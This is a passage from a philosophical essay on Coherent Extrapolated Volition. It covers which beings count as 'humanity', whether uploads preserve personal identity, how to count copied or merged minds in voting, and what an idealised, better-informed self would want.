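This is less of a problem when pointing at a file, because a pattern of bits on a disk is easier to find in a physical description than a person is. But whoever writes the answer still has the same ideas about ghosts and ancestors as everybody else, and must turn them into a formula.

### Cases absent from the lessons

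Teaching has the same problem as Armstrong's digit-labelling program, because almost every example of a person that programmers could show an AI has both one body and one continuous set of memories. To separate these two features, the lessons would have to include cases of copying and merging, and someone would have to supply the answers for those cases.

Language models are a natural way to test how a taught concept extends to new cases, because they learn the word "person" from a vast amount of human writing. A researcher could describe one case of copying in several ways, changing only the order of events, the name of the procedure or which copy tells the story. If a model counted one person when a "backup" woke up and two when a "twin" did, with the same facts in both stories, it would be a poor foundation for CEV. Consistent answers would be better, but a model could consistently apply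 a bad rule. The researcher would also have to allow for the model's training data, which includes many conflicting stories and philosophical arguments about copied people.

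## Which beings the word "humanity" picks out

Even an AI that could always recognise a person would need to know whose wishes to combine. CEV specifies humanity's, which seems clear enough today because everyone we might think of consulting belongs to the species *Homo sapiens* and has human parents and a human mind. Uploads, heavily enhanced descendants and artificial minds would have some of these features without the others, so programmers would have to decide which features they meant by "humanity".

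- If humanity is a *biological species*, its members are the living *Homo sapiens* and nobody else.
- If it is a *line of descent*, it also includes later beings who come from *Homo sapiens* in the right way, much as a family includes its future grandchildren.
- If it is a *community of minds*, it includes anyone with the right kind of mind, whether that mind runs on a brain or a computer.

### What would count as humanity's extinction

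People who study threats to human survival face the same ambiguity when they ask what it would take for humanity to end. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, argues that the answer depends on what each of us fundamentally is. Humanity ends when the organisms do if we are organisms, as the biological account holds, or when the minds do if we are minds.

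Some of the writers Sauchelli discusses do not treat membership in the human species as essential. Toby Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents we bring into existence. Hilary Greaves says that our successors evolving into a different species would not in itself be cause for concern. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, by contrast, defines humanity as "human bodies with reason, culture, and flourishing", so humanity would not exist in a future without human bodies, however well the inhabitants were doing.

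Suppose environmental damage gives all our descendants traits that lead biologists to class them as a new species. They still speak some of our languages, enjoy our books and improve on our technology. If "humanity" means our species, humanity has died out, though few people would see this as a loss. To cover this case, Sauchelli defines a property, H, which belongs to *Homo sapiens* and to any other biological organisms properly related to them. The relation can include inheriting our culture as well as our genes. This is a version of the line-of-descent reading.

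In another of Sauchelli's cases, the environment deteriorates so suddenly that people can survive only by replacing everything except the upper parts of their brains with artificial material. They might return to biological bodies later. Someone who believes that we are organisms with property H has to call this extinction, because the organisms are gone. Sauchelli suspects that many people who worry about extinction would disagree, and suggests that they would do better to think of us as minds.

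Defining humanity by what makes us what we are also has odd results. If we are minds that depend on continuous memory, an event that interrupted everybody's memory could end humanity while leaving eight billion healthy bodies. An AI that was conscious and had whatever else makes us what we are might also be one of us, so humanity might survive in a world where only such AIs remained. Sauchelli doubts that any current AI qualifies, and is not yet convinced that a digital system could have the right kind of consciousness.

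Answering "what am I?" doesn't answer "who are we?", however. Sauchelli takes "us" to mean me and each of you. But if Fred is an organism, so is his dog, and if he is a mind, an alien may be one too. To decide who else belongs to humanity, the programmers need a further condition, such as ancestry or a particular kind of mind, and each condition gives a different list of beings.

| Reading of "humanity" | An upload of Fred | A heavily enhanced descendant | An artificial mind |
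|---|---|---|---|
| Biological species | No | Only if still *Homo sapiens* | No |
| Line of descent | Not if members must be organisms, but perhaps if copying counts as descent | Yes, if the relation to us is close enough | Not if members must be organisms, but perhaps if building counts as descent |
| Community of minds | Yes, if it has the right kind of mind | Yes, unless enhancement has changed the mind too much | Yes, if it has the right kind of mind |

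The line-of-descent reading is the hardest to apply, because if a copied brain counts as a descendant, it is difficult to say why an AI trained on a library of human writing does not.

### Whether Fred could become a program

If a biological human could turn into a program, the species reading would have a strange consequence. Fred could be a member of humanity on Monday, upload himself on Tuesday and lose his membership while still existing. Eric Olson, a philosopher who defends the biological account, argues that this could never happen. Olson, in *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, grants for the sake of argument that a computer could support a conscious person, but denies that this person could be someone who used to have a human body. His main argument has three steps:

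1. We are material things, which is why we can see and touch one another.
2. A material thing can change all its matter gradually, as people do by eating and breathing, but it can't change all of it at once.
3. The usual kind of uploading transfers information from a brain to a computer, and moves none of the brain's matter.

So the person in the computer isn't Fred. Olson thinks Fred can't be sent by telegraph any more than a shoe or a dog can. No computer was ever an embryo of a few dozen cells, either.

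Olson also describes two Wittgenstein societies, each with a scan of the philosopher's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, because it feels the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real man back, to attract foreign visitors. If uploading can move a person into a computer, both societies can get what they want, but they would have to do exactly the same thing, so there would be no difference between bringing Wittgenstein back and copying him.

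One way to avoid this is to say that a person is a pattern, like the text of *Moby-Dick*, which is the same in every copy. Both societies would then get Wittgenstein. Olson replies that a person can change, for example by falling asleep and waking up, but a pattern can't. He gives more weight to the idea that things have parts in time as well as in space, so that Fred's childhood is a part of him just as his nose is. Fred could then consist of biological stages followed by digital ones, provided he had the right sort of reason to care about the digital ones. Olson tests this by imagining kidnappers who scan his brain without harming it, then let him choose whether they torture him or the upload. He would much rather they tortured the upload, which suggests to him that uploading doesn't preserve what matters. But he isn't very confident about this, and someone who already thinks of the upload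 as himself might not react the same way.

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, argues for survival by starting with a much slower procedure. Tiny machines replace the neurons of a man called Dave one at a time, each doing exactly what the old neuron did. If Dave's consciousness disappeared, it would either vanish all at once with a single replacement or fade over many. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that one neuron could make so much difference. He also finds fading implausible, because Dave would go on behaving normally and insisting that nothing had changed while he lost most of his experience. He concludes that Dave would probably remain conscious throughout.

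He then asks whether the result would still be Dave. Suppose the machines replace 1 per cent of his brain each month for 100 months, and call the man after n months Daveₙ. If Daveₙ₊₁ is always the same person as Daveₙ, then Dave₁₀₀, who is entirely artificial, is the same person as Dave. A critic could say that one of the steps kills him, but the steps can be as small as a single neuron, and people lose neurons all the time. A critic could also say that survival comes in degrees and Dave dies gradually, but then ordinary changes in the brain's matter might be killing everyone gradually too.

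If Dave can survive 100 months of this, he can presumably survive the same procedure in a few hours or minutes. If the procedure is sped up far enough, it replaces the whole brain at once, and Chalmers is less sure that Dave would survive that. The stages in between may be what makes the later man Dave, just as a ship can remain the same ship through gradual repairs but a duplicate built from scratch is a different ship. And if a machine made the upload without destroying Dave's brain, it would be natural to say that Dave was the man who still had the brain, not the upload. Chalmers leans towards thinking that a person survives destructive uploading, but he would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident that a person survives gradual uploading.

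Olson and Chalmers come closest to agreeing on gradual uploading. Olson accepts that it seems to avoid the puzzle about the two societies, and his own rule allows a material thing to change all its matter slowly. He doubts that anyone would accept gradual uploading but reject the instant kind, because the difference would need explaining. The intermediate stages Chalmers describes might explain it. But if Fred is an organism, even a gradual procedure probably doesn't move him into the computer. The organism would still be sitting in its chair with a radio link in its skull while a computer somewhere else did the thinking. So the two disagree largely about whether Fred is the organism or whatever is doing the thinking.

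Whether an upload of Fred is Fred matters more to Fred than to the programmers of CEV, who could consult the upload without knowing. If Olson is right, uploading Fred would create a new person, psychologically but not biologically human, who would belong to a community of minds whether or not Fred had survived. If Chalmers is right, leaving the upload out would take a say away from someone who already had one, which seems worse than not offering one to a newcomer. If Fred's body were still alive too, the programmers would also need a rule for how much weight to give each of them.

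### Choosing the right kind of mind

An artificial mind that was not copied from a human is a clearer test of the community-of-minds reading. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (Ward, 2025) proposes three conditions an AI would have to meet to be a person. It must have agency, adapting its behaviour in many settings to pursue coherent goals. It must understand that others have beliefs and intentions, and be able to communicate with them. And it must be self-aware, which includes being able to examine its own aims and change them. Ward found mixed evidence about the language models of the time, and knew of no tests for that last ability.

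Better tests might settle whether a particular AI meets these conditions, but not whether these are the right conditions for belonging to humanity. A newborn baby would fail all three, yet everyone agrees that babies are human. The programmers could add that anything with human parents counts automatically, but they would then be combining two readings to get the list they already wanted. Ward also points out that if a model such as GPT-4 qualified, it still wouldn't be clear whether each copy was a separate person or all the copies were the same person.

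### Why Arbital starts with the people now alive

Arbital doesn't choose between these readings. It proposes existing humans as the extrapolation base and explains why programmers shouldn't start with a larger group, such as all mammals or every intelligent being in the universe.

One reason to include only people at the start is that the extrapolated people can add others later, whereas a mistaken inclusion might be permanent. Another is that other beings might turn out to want terrible things. In Arbital's hypothetical example, extrapolated animals outvote people and choose to become God-Emperors who rule over other, suffering animals. Intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe might have wishes as alien to us as those of a parasitic wasp.

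These are sensible worries, but Arbital admits that they would also support a much smaller base. The people who paid for the AI could say that including everyone else might be a mistake, that they could always add them later, and that everyone else's extrapolated wishes might contain something horrible. So most of the case for consulting all living humans has to rest on Arbital's other reason, that "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everybody in the current political process. Living people who were excluded might withdraw their support or start a fight over who controls the world, while other mammals and the dead would not.

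Arbital includes babies and uncontacted tribes, though they won't rebuke anyone either. It notes that their relatives might take offence and that an exception would complicate the boundary. But it also argues on moral grounds that ignoring powerless living people would make the programmers jerks, especially as those people will have to live in the resulting future. Programmers who cared only about preventing a fight could quite safely leave out an uncontacted tribe, because it has no relatives who follow AI policy.

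Animals might still do well under this plan, because people who care about them can use their own share of influence to protect them. According to Arbital, a small, strongly opposed minority should be able to prevent cruelty that the majority doesn't much want. Arbital also considers a case in which 90 per cent of people, even after extrapolation, would enjoy owning artificial people as slaves. Fairness to that 90 per cent would then conflict with fairness to the slaves, whom the programmers never consulted because they weren't existing humans. The contributors' veto guards against this, but the artificial people would still rely on someone else to object for them.

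### Other boundaries people might settle on

A boundary can prevent a fight only if people agree on it. The commenter on Arbital's page who listed alternatives, such as including the dead or weighting people by influence, doubts that they would. The commenter asks what you should do if you were about to become dictator of the world and didn't want to be a jerk. You could divide all resources equally among living people or leave things as they are, but people would have reasonable objections to both. A defender of equal weights might say that a superintelligence will create so much wealth that the division hardly matters. The commenter agrees for people who just want a happy, ordinary life. But many people also care about what happens in the rest of the world, and acting on their preferences uses resources that could have gone towards satisfying other people's.

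Some of the commenter's alternatives change who is in the base, and others change only how much each member counts. The case for limiting the base to living people seems stronger than the case for weighting them equally. Almost everyone can tell who is alive, and any addition invites more, since someone who wants to include animals will meet someone else who wants to include their own dead ancestors. Equal weighting is familiar from elections, and outsiders could check whether the programmers had followed it. But powerful people are the most able to start the fight, and it's hard to think of a negotiation among them that ended with everyone in the world having an equal say.

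### Including every sentient being

In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, Moret proposes extrapolating the volition of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have conscious experiences that feel good or bad to them. The process would include new sentient beings as soon as they existed.

The argument begins with two versions of CEV that almost nobody would accept, one that extrapolates only the head of the company that builds the AI and one that extrapolates only men. Perhaps well-informed men would care about women as much as about themselves, but women would be taking a serious risk by relying on that. Moret says that animals take the same kind of risk when CEV extrapolates only humans, and that our record gives them less reason for confidence. People already cause enormous suffering on factory farms because they like the taste of meat. A civilisation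 with a superintelligence could do far more harm, for example by spreading wild animals to other planets or running vast numbers of simulations that contain suffering minds. If the victims had a say as soon as they came into existence, their wish not to suffer would count heavily against causing such harm.

This is a good reply to the claim that programmers can safely leave animals for later, because animals would then be included only if humans turn out to care about them. Moret also answers the appeal to simplicity by pointing out that extrapolating just one person would be simpler still. And if it would be unfair to leave out babies because they can't speak up, it seems unfair to leave out pigs for the same reason.

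"Sentient" is no clearer than "human", and its unclear cases matter more. Moret would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. By one estimate there are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. If the AI gave each ant one-millionth of a person's weight, ants together would have 2.5 times as much weight as humanity. The few unclear cases among living humans are very unlikely to have that much influence.

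Extrapolated ants might be wise and generous and vote differently from ordinary ants, but nobody knows what it would mean for an ant to know more and think faster while remaining the same ant. Moret concedes that we have no idea what a squirrel's extrapolated preferences would look like, but argues that all sentient beings would share the wish to avoid terrible suffering. That shared wish might be enough to prevent the worst outcomes, but it would help much less in choosing among the others.

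Moret doesn't claim that programmers should definitely adopt the proposal. A version that went slightly wrong might create huge numbers of digital minds and misjudge their suffering, and people who preferred ordinary CEV might react so badly that animals ended up worse off. So even anyone who favors a much wider base has to consider who could start a conflict over it.

### Whether the boundary needs a correct concept of humanity

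A boundary meant to prevent conflict doesn't have to be correct. Two countries can agree on a river as their border without a theory of where one nation naturally ends and the other begins. Similarly, programmers can write "all human beings alive on this date" without settling exactly what "humanity" means, so long as there are no uploads or artificial persons yet. The different readings of "humanity" would disagree about a few cases, such as a body that machines keep alive after its mind has gone, but they would all include nearly everyone now living.

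The agreement would end once uploads or artificial persons existed. If they also ran companies or controlled weapons, leaving them out might start the fight that the boundary was supposed to prevent. The programmers would then have a reason to include them even if they weren't human in any sense. The same reasoning would give the programmers no grounds for including a single powerless upload, even if it were Fred. A boundary that exists only to keep the peace depends on who has power, and it includes all of humanity today only if enough powerful people would object to leaving anyone out.

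Programmers who want to protect the powerless need a moral reason, as Arbital does for including babies and uncontacted tribes. But that reason doesn't require a correct concept of humanity either. The tribe should have a say because its members have wishes and will live with the result, which would still be true if biologists revised their definition of *Homo sapiens*. Whether an upload or a pig should also have a say is a moral question that a better definition of "human" wouldn't settle.

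## How to count people who are copied, split or merged

Anyone who wants CEV to weigh all views equally has to decide whether each of a thousand copies of one man counts as much as his neighbour, and how much weight to give a mind formed by merging two others.

The question already arises without new technology, in people with dissociative identity disorder. They seem to have two or more personalities, called alters, which take turns in control and often don't share memories. If alters are separate people, perhaps the AI should count their wishes separately.

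### One brain, perhaps two people

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom lists beings whose place in CEV's extrapolation base is unclear. They include embryos, people with severe dementia and split-brain patients, in whom surgeons have cut the main connection between the halves of the brain, usually to treat epilepsy. Bostrom asks whether each half should get its own weight, and whether that weight should equal a normal whole brain's. If so, the operation would double a patient's influence over the future. Splitting one person's weight equally between the halves avoids this, and still lets the AI detect whether they want different things.

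Whether alters count as one person or several affects how much weight their wishes get, as well as the total number of people. Yudkowsky wants the AI to give less weight to a muddled volition, meaning one that contradicts itself. Suppose a woman has one alter who longs to live by the sea and another who can't bear it. If she is one person, her volition about the sea is muddled and should count for little. If the alters are two people, they disagree with each other but neither is muddled, so the AI should count both wishes in full.

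In Derek Parfit's case of division, each half of a person's brain goes into a different body. When a machine copies Fred, people can call the man who still has Fred's old brain the original, but after a division neither man has a better claim to that title. A rule that gave Fred's vote to the original would leave both men without one, so the rule also has to specify who inherits his vote when there is no original.

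Parfit also imagined a man who can divide his mind for a few minutes. In a physics exam, he works on a problem in two ways at once and then reunites the halves. If the AI counted minds while his was divided, he might have two votes, though he would have only one before the division and after the reunion.

### Ten people and two options

Suppose ten people have to choose between X and Y. Four, including Fred, want X, and six want Y. Fred makes four copies of himself, so there are 14 minds. In the last row of the table, Fred makes no copies, but the six Y-supporters merge in pairs.

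| What happens | One vote per running mind | One vote per original person |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody copies or merges | Y wins 6 to 4 | Y wins 6 to 4 |
| Fred makes four copies, who all want X | X wins 8 to 6 | Y wins 6 to 4 |
| Two of those copies come to prefer Y | Y wins 8 to 6 | Y wins 6.4 to 3.6 |
| The six Y-supporters merge into three minds | X wins 4 to 3 | Y wins 6 to 4 |

The 6.4 comes from dividing Fred's one vote equally among him and his four copies. Each has a fifth of a vote, so the two who changed their minds move 0.4 of a vote from X to Y. The AI could also treat all five as one undecided person. If it then ignored him on this question, Y would win 6 to 3.

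In the last row, nobody has changed their mind about X or Y, but counting running minds reverses the result. The Y-supporters could win only by not merging. If each merged pair still counts as two, people can merge without losing influence.

Keeping the weight also has odd results when people on opposite sides merge. Suppose Fred merges with one of the Y-supporters, and the resulting mind prefers X. Giving that mind a weight of two ties X with Y at 5 to 5. One might say that the mind knows everything both people knew and so deserves both their votes, but the Y-supporter's friends might say that Fred has absorbed her and taken her vote.

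Merging might also be gradual. If two people linked their brains and shared a little more each year, there might be no single day when two minds became one. An AI that counted running minds would still have to cut the total by one vote at some point. It wouldn't need to find that point if the pair kept a combined weight of two throughout.

### Four counting rules

The simplest rule is one vote for each *running mind*. It rests on the idea that whoever has to live with the outcome should have a say in it. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, give this some support by proposing that two runs of the same program produce "twice as much" conscious experience as one. On that view, a plan that hurts Fred and a thousand copies of him does about a thousand times as much harm as one that hurts only Fred. But this is a better argument for giving weight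 to the copies' welfare than for giving them votes, because someone with a single vote can still care about a thousand suffering people.

The rule works badly for minds that exist only briefly. A company could run a billion copies of its founder for an hour while the AI was counting, then delete them. Even if nobody cheated, the electorate might change every hour. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that owners may keep deleting obsolete digital minds and replacing them with the latest version, which could produce enormous numbers of short lives.

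Giving one vote to each *original person*, to share among any copies, prevents this. The rule is meant to stop people from gaining power over others by duplicating themselves, but it is harder to defend once the copies have lived apart. Suppose Fred's four copies leave him at 30 and spend the next century in different countries, where they raise families and come to disagree about almost everything. Each would still have only a fifth of a vote, while four ordinary children would have a full vote each, even if they turned out more like Fred than his copies did. If Fred and all his copies instead divided in two every ten years, after a century there would be 1,024 of them, each with less than a thousandth of a vote.

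A copy could be given a full vote only after about as long as it takes to raise a child, but that delay alone wouldn't stop copying from being an easier way to get votes than parenthood. A parent can raise only a few children at once, while a data centre might run a million copies for 18 years. Copying would also have to be about as demanding as parenthood. And the original-person rule doesn't cover an artificial mind that wasn't copied from anyone.

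A third possibility is to count each *distinct volition* once, however many minds have it. CEV is supposed to find out what people want, and a second mind with exactly the same wishes as the first adds no information.

Counting each distinct wish once would also give separate people a single vote if they agreed. If eight billion people came to share one wish and ten others each wanted something different, the ten would have ten votes and the eight billion would have one. Extrapolation is meant to remove the mistakes that keep people apart, so people would lose influence under this rule as extrapolation brought them into agreement. The AI could instead compare whole minds, so that people with the same wish but different lives counted separately. But then Fred's copies would become distinct as soon as their experiences differed even slightly, and the AI would again be counting every running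 mind. It would need a threshold for how different two minds must be to count separately, and someone would have to choose it.

The fourth rule gives influence in proportion to *computing resources*. Its moral basis is that the total amount of thinking or experience matters, however it is divided among minds. Splitting and merging then cause no trouble by themselves. If Fred and his four copies share the computer that used to run one of them, each runs at a fifth of the speed, and Y still wins by 6 to 4. But the rule lets people buy votes. If Fred buys four more computers, X wins by 8 to 6.

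Speed could have the same effect as numbers. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could probably run at least thousands of times faster than ours. They argue that the time such a mind experiences is the right measure of how much it gains from a longer life. If votes followed the same measure, one mind running a thousand times faster than a human would outvote 999 people. If votes were instead proportional to the amount of computing a mind uses, an engineer could halve Fred's vote by rewriting his program so that exactly the same thoughts use half as much computing, and Fred couldn't notice any change.

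### Elections with digital voters

Shulman and Bostrom point out that under ordinary democratic principles, digital minds would gain political control once they greatly outnumbered humans, including control of property law and state payments. They compare this with a world where people could pour garden waste into a machine and get a baby every few minutes. Such a society would probably restrict reproduction, if only because its welfare system would otherwise go bankrupt. If people could make exact duplicates of themselves, they would also change their constitutions so that elections didn't depend on who could afford the most "voting-clones". Shulman and Bostrom suggest, as one possible change, that the creator share voting power with the copies, as in the original-person rule.

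According to their later paper, once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. Regulation would let every existing mind keep a full vote, but it might have to be severe. *Ideas wanted*, a post from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asks LessWrong readers what would become of democracy if uploads could copy themselves. One commenter objects that one vote per copy would lead to huge restrictions on legal copying, although anyone rich enough to run copies would probably want them. Otherwise, most copies would have no vote. The commenter also doubts that democracy would suit uploads at all, since people have equal rights partly because their needs and abilities are so similar, and uploads could differ much more.

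Sharing a vote seems to conflict with another principle that both papers discuss, which is that two beings who function in the same way and have the same conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came into existence. Fred's copy would have a fifth of a vote, while someone born in the usual way with an identical mind would have a whole one. Bostrom and Shulman reply that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment. They suggest, for example, that society might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to reduce the incentive to make them.

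That might work as a deterrent, but it would also punish the copies. A copy who never asked to exist could complain that he had lost most of his vote because of somebody else's crime. We don't take votes from people whose parents broke the law in having them. But if the copy's creator can count on his support, giving the copy a full vote is much like giving the creator another one.

Shulman and Bostrom say in a footnote that it may be unclear whether an exact copy would be a distinct person or another instance of the same one. The later paper adds that two copies may resemble each other more closely than a man of 80 resembles himself at 20. Since we hold the man of 80 responsible for what he did at 20, groups of copies might share rights and responsibilities too. *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* objects that the paper seems to adapt the spirit of the Universal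 Declaration of Human Rights without noticing a problem in the ontology that the Declaration relies on. The objection has some force here, because copies can share a right only after someone has decided which of them belong to the same group.

A compromise over resources may sometimes make the count unnecessary. Shulman and Bostrom imagine giving 99.99 per cent of all resources to digital minds that benefit from them very efficiently, and 0.01 per cent to humans. For someone who only wants to maximise total well-being, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving the digital minds everything. From an ordinary human point of view, it may be at least 90 per cent as good as giving humans everything, because the economy would be so much larger. Fred's copies and his neighbours might reach a similar bargain over land or computing power without knowing exactly how many people there were, though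 they would find it harder to compromise on whether to allow copying.

### What voting theory proves about duplicates

Economists and computer scientists study a related problem in online polls, where one person can vote under several names. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, picture a voter at a computer who keeps refreshing a page and choosing the same option. They look for voting rules that meet two conditions:

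- *False-name-proofness* means that nobody gets a result they like better by casting the same vote again under another name.
- *Participation* means that nobody gets a result they like better by staying at home.

Together, these conditions imply that a duplicate vote can never change the result. Suppose Fred votes and then adds a duplicate. By the first condition, he likes the result without the duplicate at least as well as the result with it. The second condition applies to the duplicate as if it were another voter, and it has Fred's preferences, so he also likes the result with the duplicate at least as well as the result without it. In this model, nobody is indifferent between two different results, so the two results must be the same.

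The argument applies equally to removing duplicates. If four people vote for X and six for Y, removing all but one vote on each side can't change the result. So a 6–4 vote must have the same winner as a 1–1 vote, and so must a vote of 8–6 or a billion to one. Such a rule depends only on which preferences at least one person holds, not on how many people hold them, so it is the distinct-volition rule again.

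A third condition, neutrality, requires the rule to treat X and Y alike. In a 1–1 vote, swapping the names of the options should then swap the winner. But after the swap there is still one vote for each option, and Bonifacio and Fioravanti prove that under a rule meeting the first two conditions, the result can't depend on who cast which vote. The winner should therefore stay the same, which is a contradiction. Ordinary majority voting has this problem with exact ties, which people settle by tossing a coin. Ignoring duplicates makes the problem much worse because it turns every disagreement into a tie.

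The remaining rules are roughly coin tosses. According to Bonifacio and Fioravanti, Vincent Conitzer found all the voting rules that use chance, treat all voters equally and all options equally, encourage participation, and give nobody a reason to cast extra votes, even ones that differ from the first. Each of these rules has some fixed probability of choosing an option at random. Otherwise, it picks two options at random. If every voter prefers the same one, that option wins, and if they disagree, a fair coin decides.

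With only two options, X and Y, this rule gives each a 50 per cent chance whenever even one person disagrees with everybody else. It can do a little better with three options. Suppose people disagree about A and B, but everybody ranks C, being turned into paperclips, last. If the rule never chooses completely at random, A and B each have a 50 per cent chance and C has none. But if a single person ranks A first, C second and B last, C's chance rises to one in six.

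The results are somewhat better for packages of separate measures. Bonifacio and Fioravanti report that Fioravanti and Massó (2024) consider voters whose opinion of each measure doesn't depend on which others pass, and require that nobody can gain by lying and that every package is a possible result. Under the rules that meet these conditions and resist duplicates, each measure either passes with a single vote in favour or needs everyone's vote.

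Requiring unanimity has some appeal for CEV, since Yudkowsky wants objections to count for more than instructions. It also means that 201 Freds can block no more than one Fred can. But one person in eight billion could stop the AI from preventing a disaster. Bonifacio and Fioravanti also show how much depends on people judging each measure separately. They imagine a hiring committee member who would gladly employ either of two brilliant professors, but not both, because the two would fight. If voters may have even one preference like this, no rule can resist duplicates, satisfy participation and also meet three other conditions: every package is a possible outcome, the rule treats all measures alike, and the result depends only on each voter's favourite package.

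All these theorems concern rules that can't tell a duplicate from a stranger who happens to agree. An AI that knew Fred's history could group all the minds that came from him, count the group once, and hold a majority vote among groups. That would treat X and Y alike, apart from exact ties, and Fred would gain nothing by copying himself. But the AI would need to know which relation between two minds makes them one voter, and it couldn't learn that from their votes.

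The online poll also differs morally from Fred's world. Ignoring the extra names in the poll wrongs nobody, because they don't belong to real people. But if Fred's copies are people, a rule that makes their votes worthless prevents cheating by disenfranchising them. Some designers of online systems instead charge for each vote. Bonifacio and Fioravanti give the example of blockchains, shared digital records whose users sometimes vote on how to run them. Charging discourages fake voters, but like counting computing resources, it favours whoever has the most to spend.

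### Counting everyone before copying begins

The main defence of CEV is still to take the snapshot before anyone can copy or merge. At present, the four counting rules give nearly the same answer, because there are about eight billion running human minds, each is an original person, no two have exactly the same wishes, and their brains have roughly similar computing power. The programmers can therefore count people without deciding which rule is right.

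The cases that already exist would remain. If one person in a hundred had five alters, and each counted separately, the total would rise by only 4 per cent, so the AI could try counting both ways and would probably get the same answer on most questions. The programmers would have to be careful about announcing the date, however, because if copying were already possible, people would have a strong reason to copy themselves before it.

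Yet copies can return during the extrapolation. Yudkowsky describes the ideal version as watching what someone's opinion would be after growing up for fifty years. If uploading arrives in year ten, the Fred in the snapshot may lead to five Freds by year fifty, and they may disagree about X and Y. The AI then has to turn five opinions back into one volition. The obvious method is to give the Fred in the snapshot a weight of one and divide it among his successors, much as the AI would divide it among his possible futures if he never copied himself. That seems reasonable, but it applies the original-person rule. So a snapshot lets the programmers avoid choosing a rule for the people it contains, but they may still need one for those people's successors.

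The snapshot also leaves the permanent rule to the successor procedure, which people choose to replace the first version. The defence looks fairly strong here. Nobody starts with extra votes, so the eight billion can consider copying without relying on a rule that circularly endorses itself. Future copies would also be better represented than artificial minds built from nothing. Fred can expect that someone with his memories will one day wake up as a copy, so he has a reason to care how society treats copies. Parfit would say he has this reason even if the copy isn't strictly him. People who think, as Olson does, that no upload could be them might care much less, and so might anyone who never intends to make copies.

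The eight billion might not agree, though. If 55 per cent still favoured counting original people after extrapolation and 45 per cent favoured counting running minds, there would be no coherent answer. Yudkowsky wants the AI to leave options open in such cases, but the first person to make a million copies would force a choice before anyone had agreed on a rule. People might agree more easily on a temporary limit on copying than on a permanent counting rule. A limit would keep the population close to its size in the snapshot, but it would restrict those who wanted to make copies in the meantime.

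## Whether someone who knows more and thinks faster is still the same person

Suppose the programmers have found a fair way to count people, and Fred, a hunter-gatherer, has one vote. The AI still has to work out how he would use it if he knew more and thought faster. To answer Yudkowsky's question about the code of a superintelligence, Fred would have to learn new skills and reject many of his people's beliefs. Today's Fred might not recognise the future Freds who could answer it.

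Those Freds might still be Fred, much as a son who comes home after decades abroad is still the son, even if he is hard to recognise. Or they might be strangers with Fred's childhood memories, in which case he has no special reason to follow their opinions. CEV only makes sense if the first description is closer to the truth.

### What "knew more" leaves open

In a comment on a LessWrong post, Yudkowsky describes the simplest way to give someone more knowledge. The AI builds a model of how a man makes decisions, which predicts that he will drink a glass of bleach because he thinks it is water. If the AI can separate what he ultimately wants from what he believes, it can replace his beliefs with its own and run the model again, which then predicts that he would ask for water.

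This works because the man already has the concepts of water and poison. Fred has no concept of an AI, so his teacher has to choose a vocabulary. The teacher could compare an AI to a tool, a servant, a child or a god. Each comparison is partly right, and each would stir different feelings, since Fred may think it cruel to lock up a child but sensible to lock up a tool. The teacher could instead give him entirely new concepts, but Fred would then have to decide how much he cares about things he has no feelings about yet.

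The order of the lessons may also matter, because people form habits and attachments as they learn. A Fred who spent years fishing with his grandfather before he heard that fish feel pain might want something different from a Fred who heard it as a small child. Order wouldn't matter to an ideal reasoner whose values stayed fixed. If Fred were such a reasoner and started with even odds that fish feel pain, and one discovery multiplied the odds by four while another halved them, he would end at 2 to 1 whichever he heard first. Ten lessons can come in 3,628,800 orders. The AI could try many of them and keep what the resulting Freds have in common, but it would need some rule about which orders count as reasonable.

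Arbital's version of extrapolated volition is based on what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew. Fred would have to absorb all of that. At a book a day, he would need more than 27,000 years to read ten million books, and he would forget almost all of them. Someone would have to enlarge his memory or change how he reads, and there are many ways to do either.

### What "thought faster" covers

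Thinking faster, taken literally, is the mildest of the improvements, since a faster calculator gives the same answers sooner. But Yudkowsky "arbitrarily" extends the phrase to cover extra neurons and computing power, which he treats as "straightforward transforms" of existing mental processes. Unlike an extra week of thought, which lets the same mind take more steps, extra neurons might allow steps that the old mind could never have taken, however long it had.

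To give Fred more neurons, the AI has to choose where to put them. If it doubles the parts of his brain that handle arithmetic, he will presumably be better at arithmetic. If it doubles the parts that let him feel other people's distress, he may become kinder, or he may be too upset to think. The word "smarter" leaves open which parts should grow and by how much, and the choice could easily affect what he wants.

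Yudkowsky intends his measure of distance to allow for such changes, but he suspects it depends partly on what people are used to. He thinks that if people routinely modified their own minds, they would regard a modified Fred's regrets much as we regard Fred's regret at picking the wrong box.

### Advice from a better-informed self

Long before CEV, philosophers were using improved versions of people to explain what is good for someone. They started from the observation that getting what we want can disappoint us. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who is desperate to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know that they are incompatible. We may also not want things we would love. Someone who has never tasted pineapple may have no desire for it and still benefit from eating some.

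Full-information accounts say that what is good for a person is what that person would want if fully informed. Richard Brandt defended a similar account in 1979, though he required only the information available to the person. But an informed person sometimes needs different things from an uninformed one. In the LessWrong post, crazy88 and a co-author give the example of someone who wants to see a film. She should look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would have no reason to, because she would already know.

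Peter Railton's 1986 version avoids this by using what philosophers call an ideal adviser. Fred's ideal adviser, Fred+, is a fully and vividly informed Fred who makes no errors of reasoning. Something is good for Fred if Fred+, thinking about Fred's situation, would want Fred to want it.

Full-information theories are appealing partly because they tie Fred's good to his own motives. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995) asks why anyone should care about their own good if it had nothing to do with their motives. Under these theories, more information corrects Fred's mistakes without imposing someone else's values on him.

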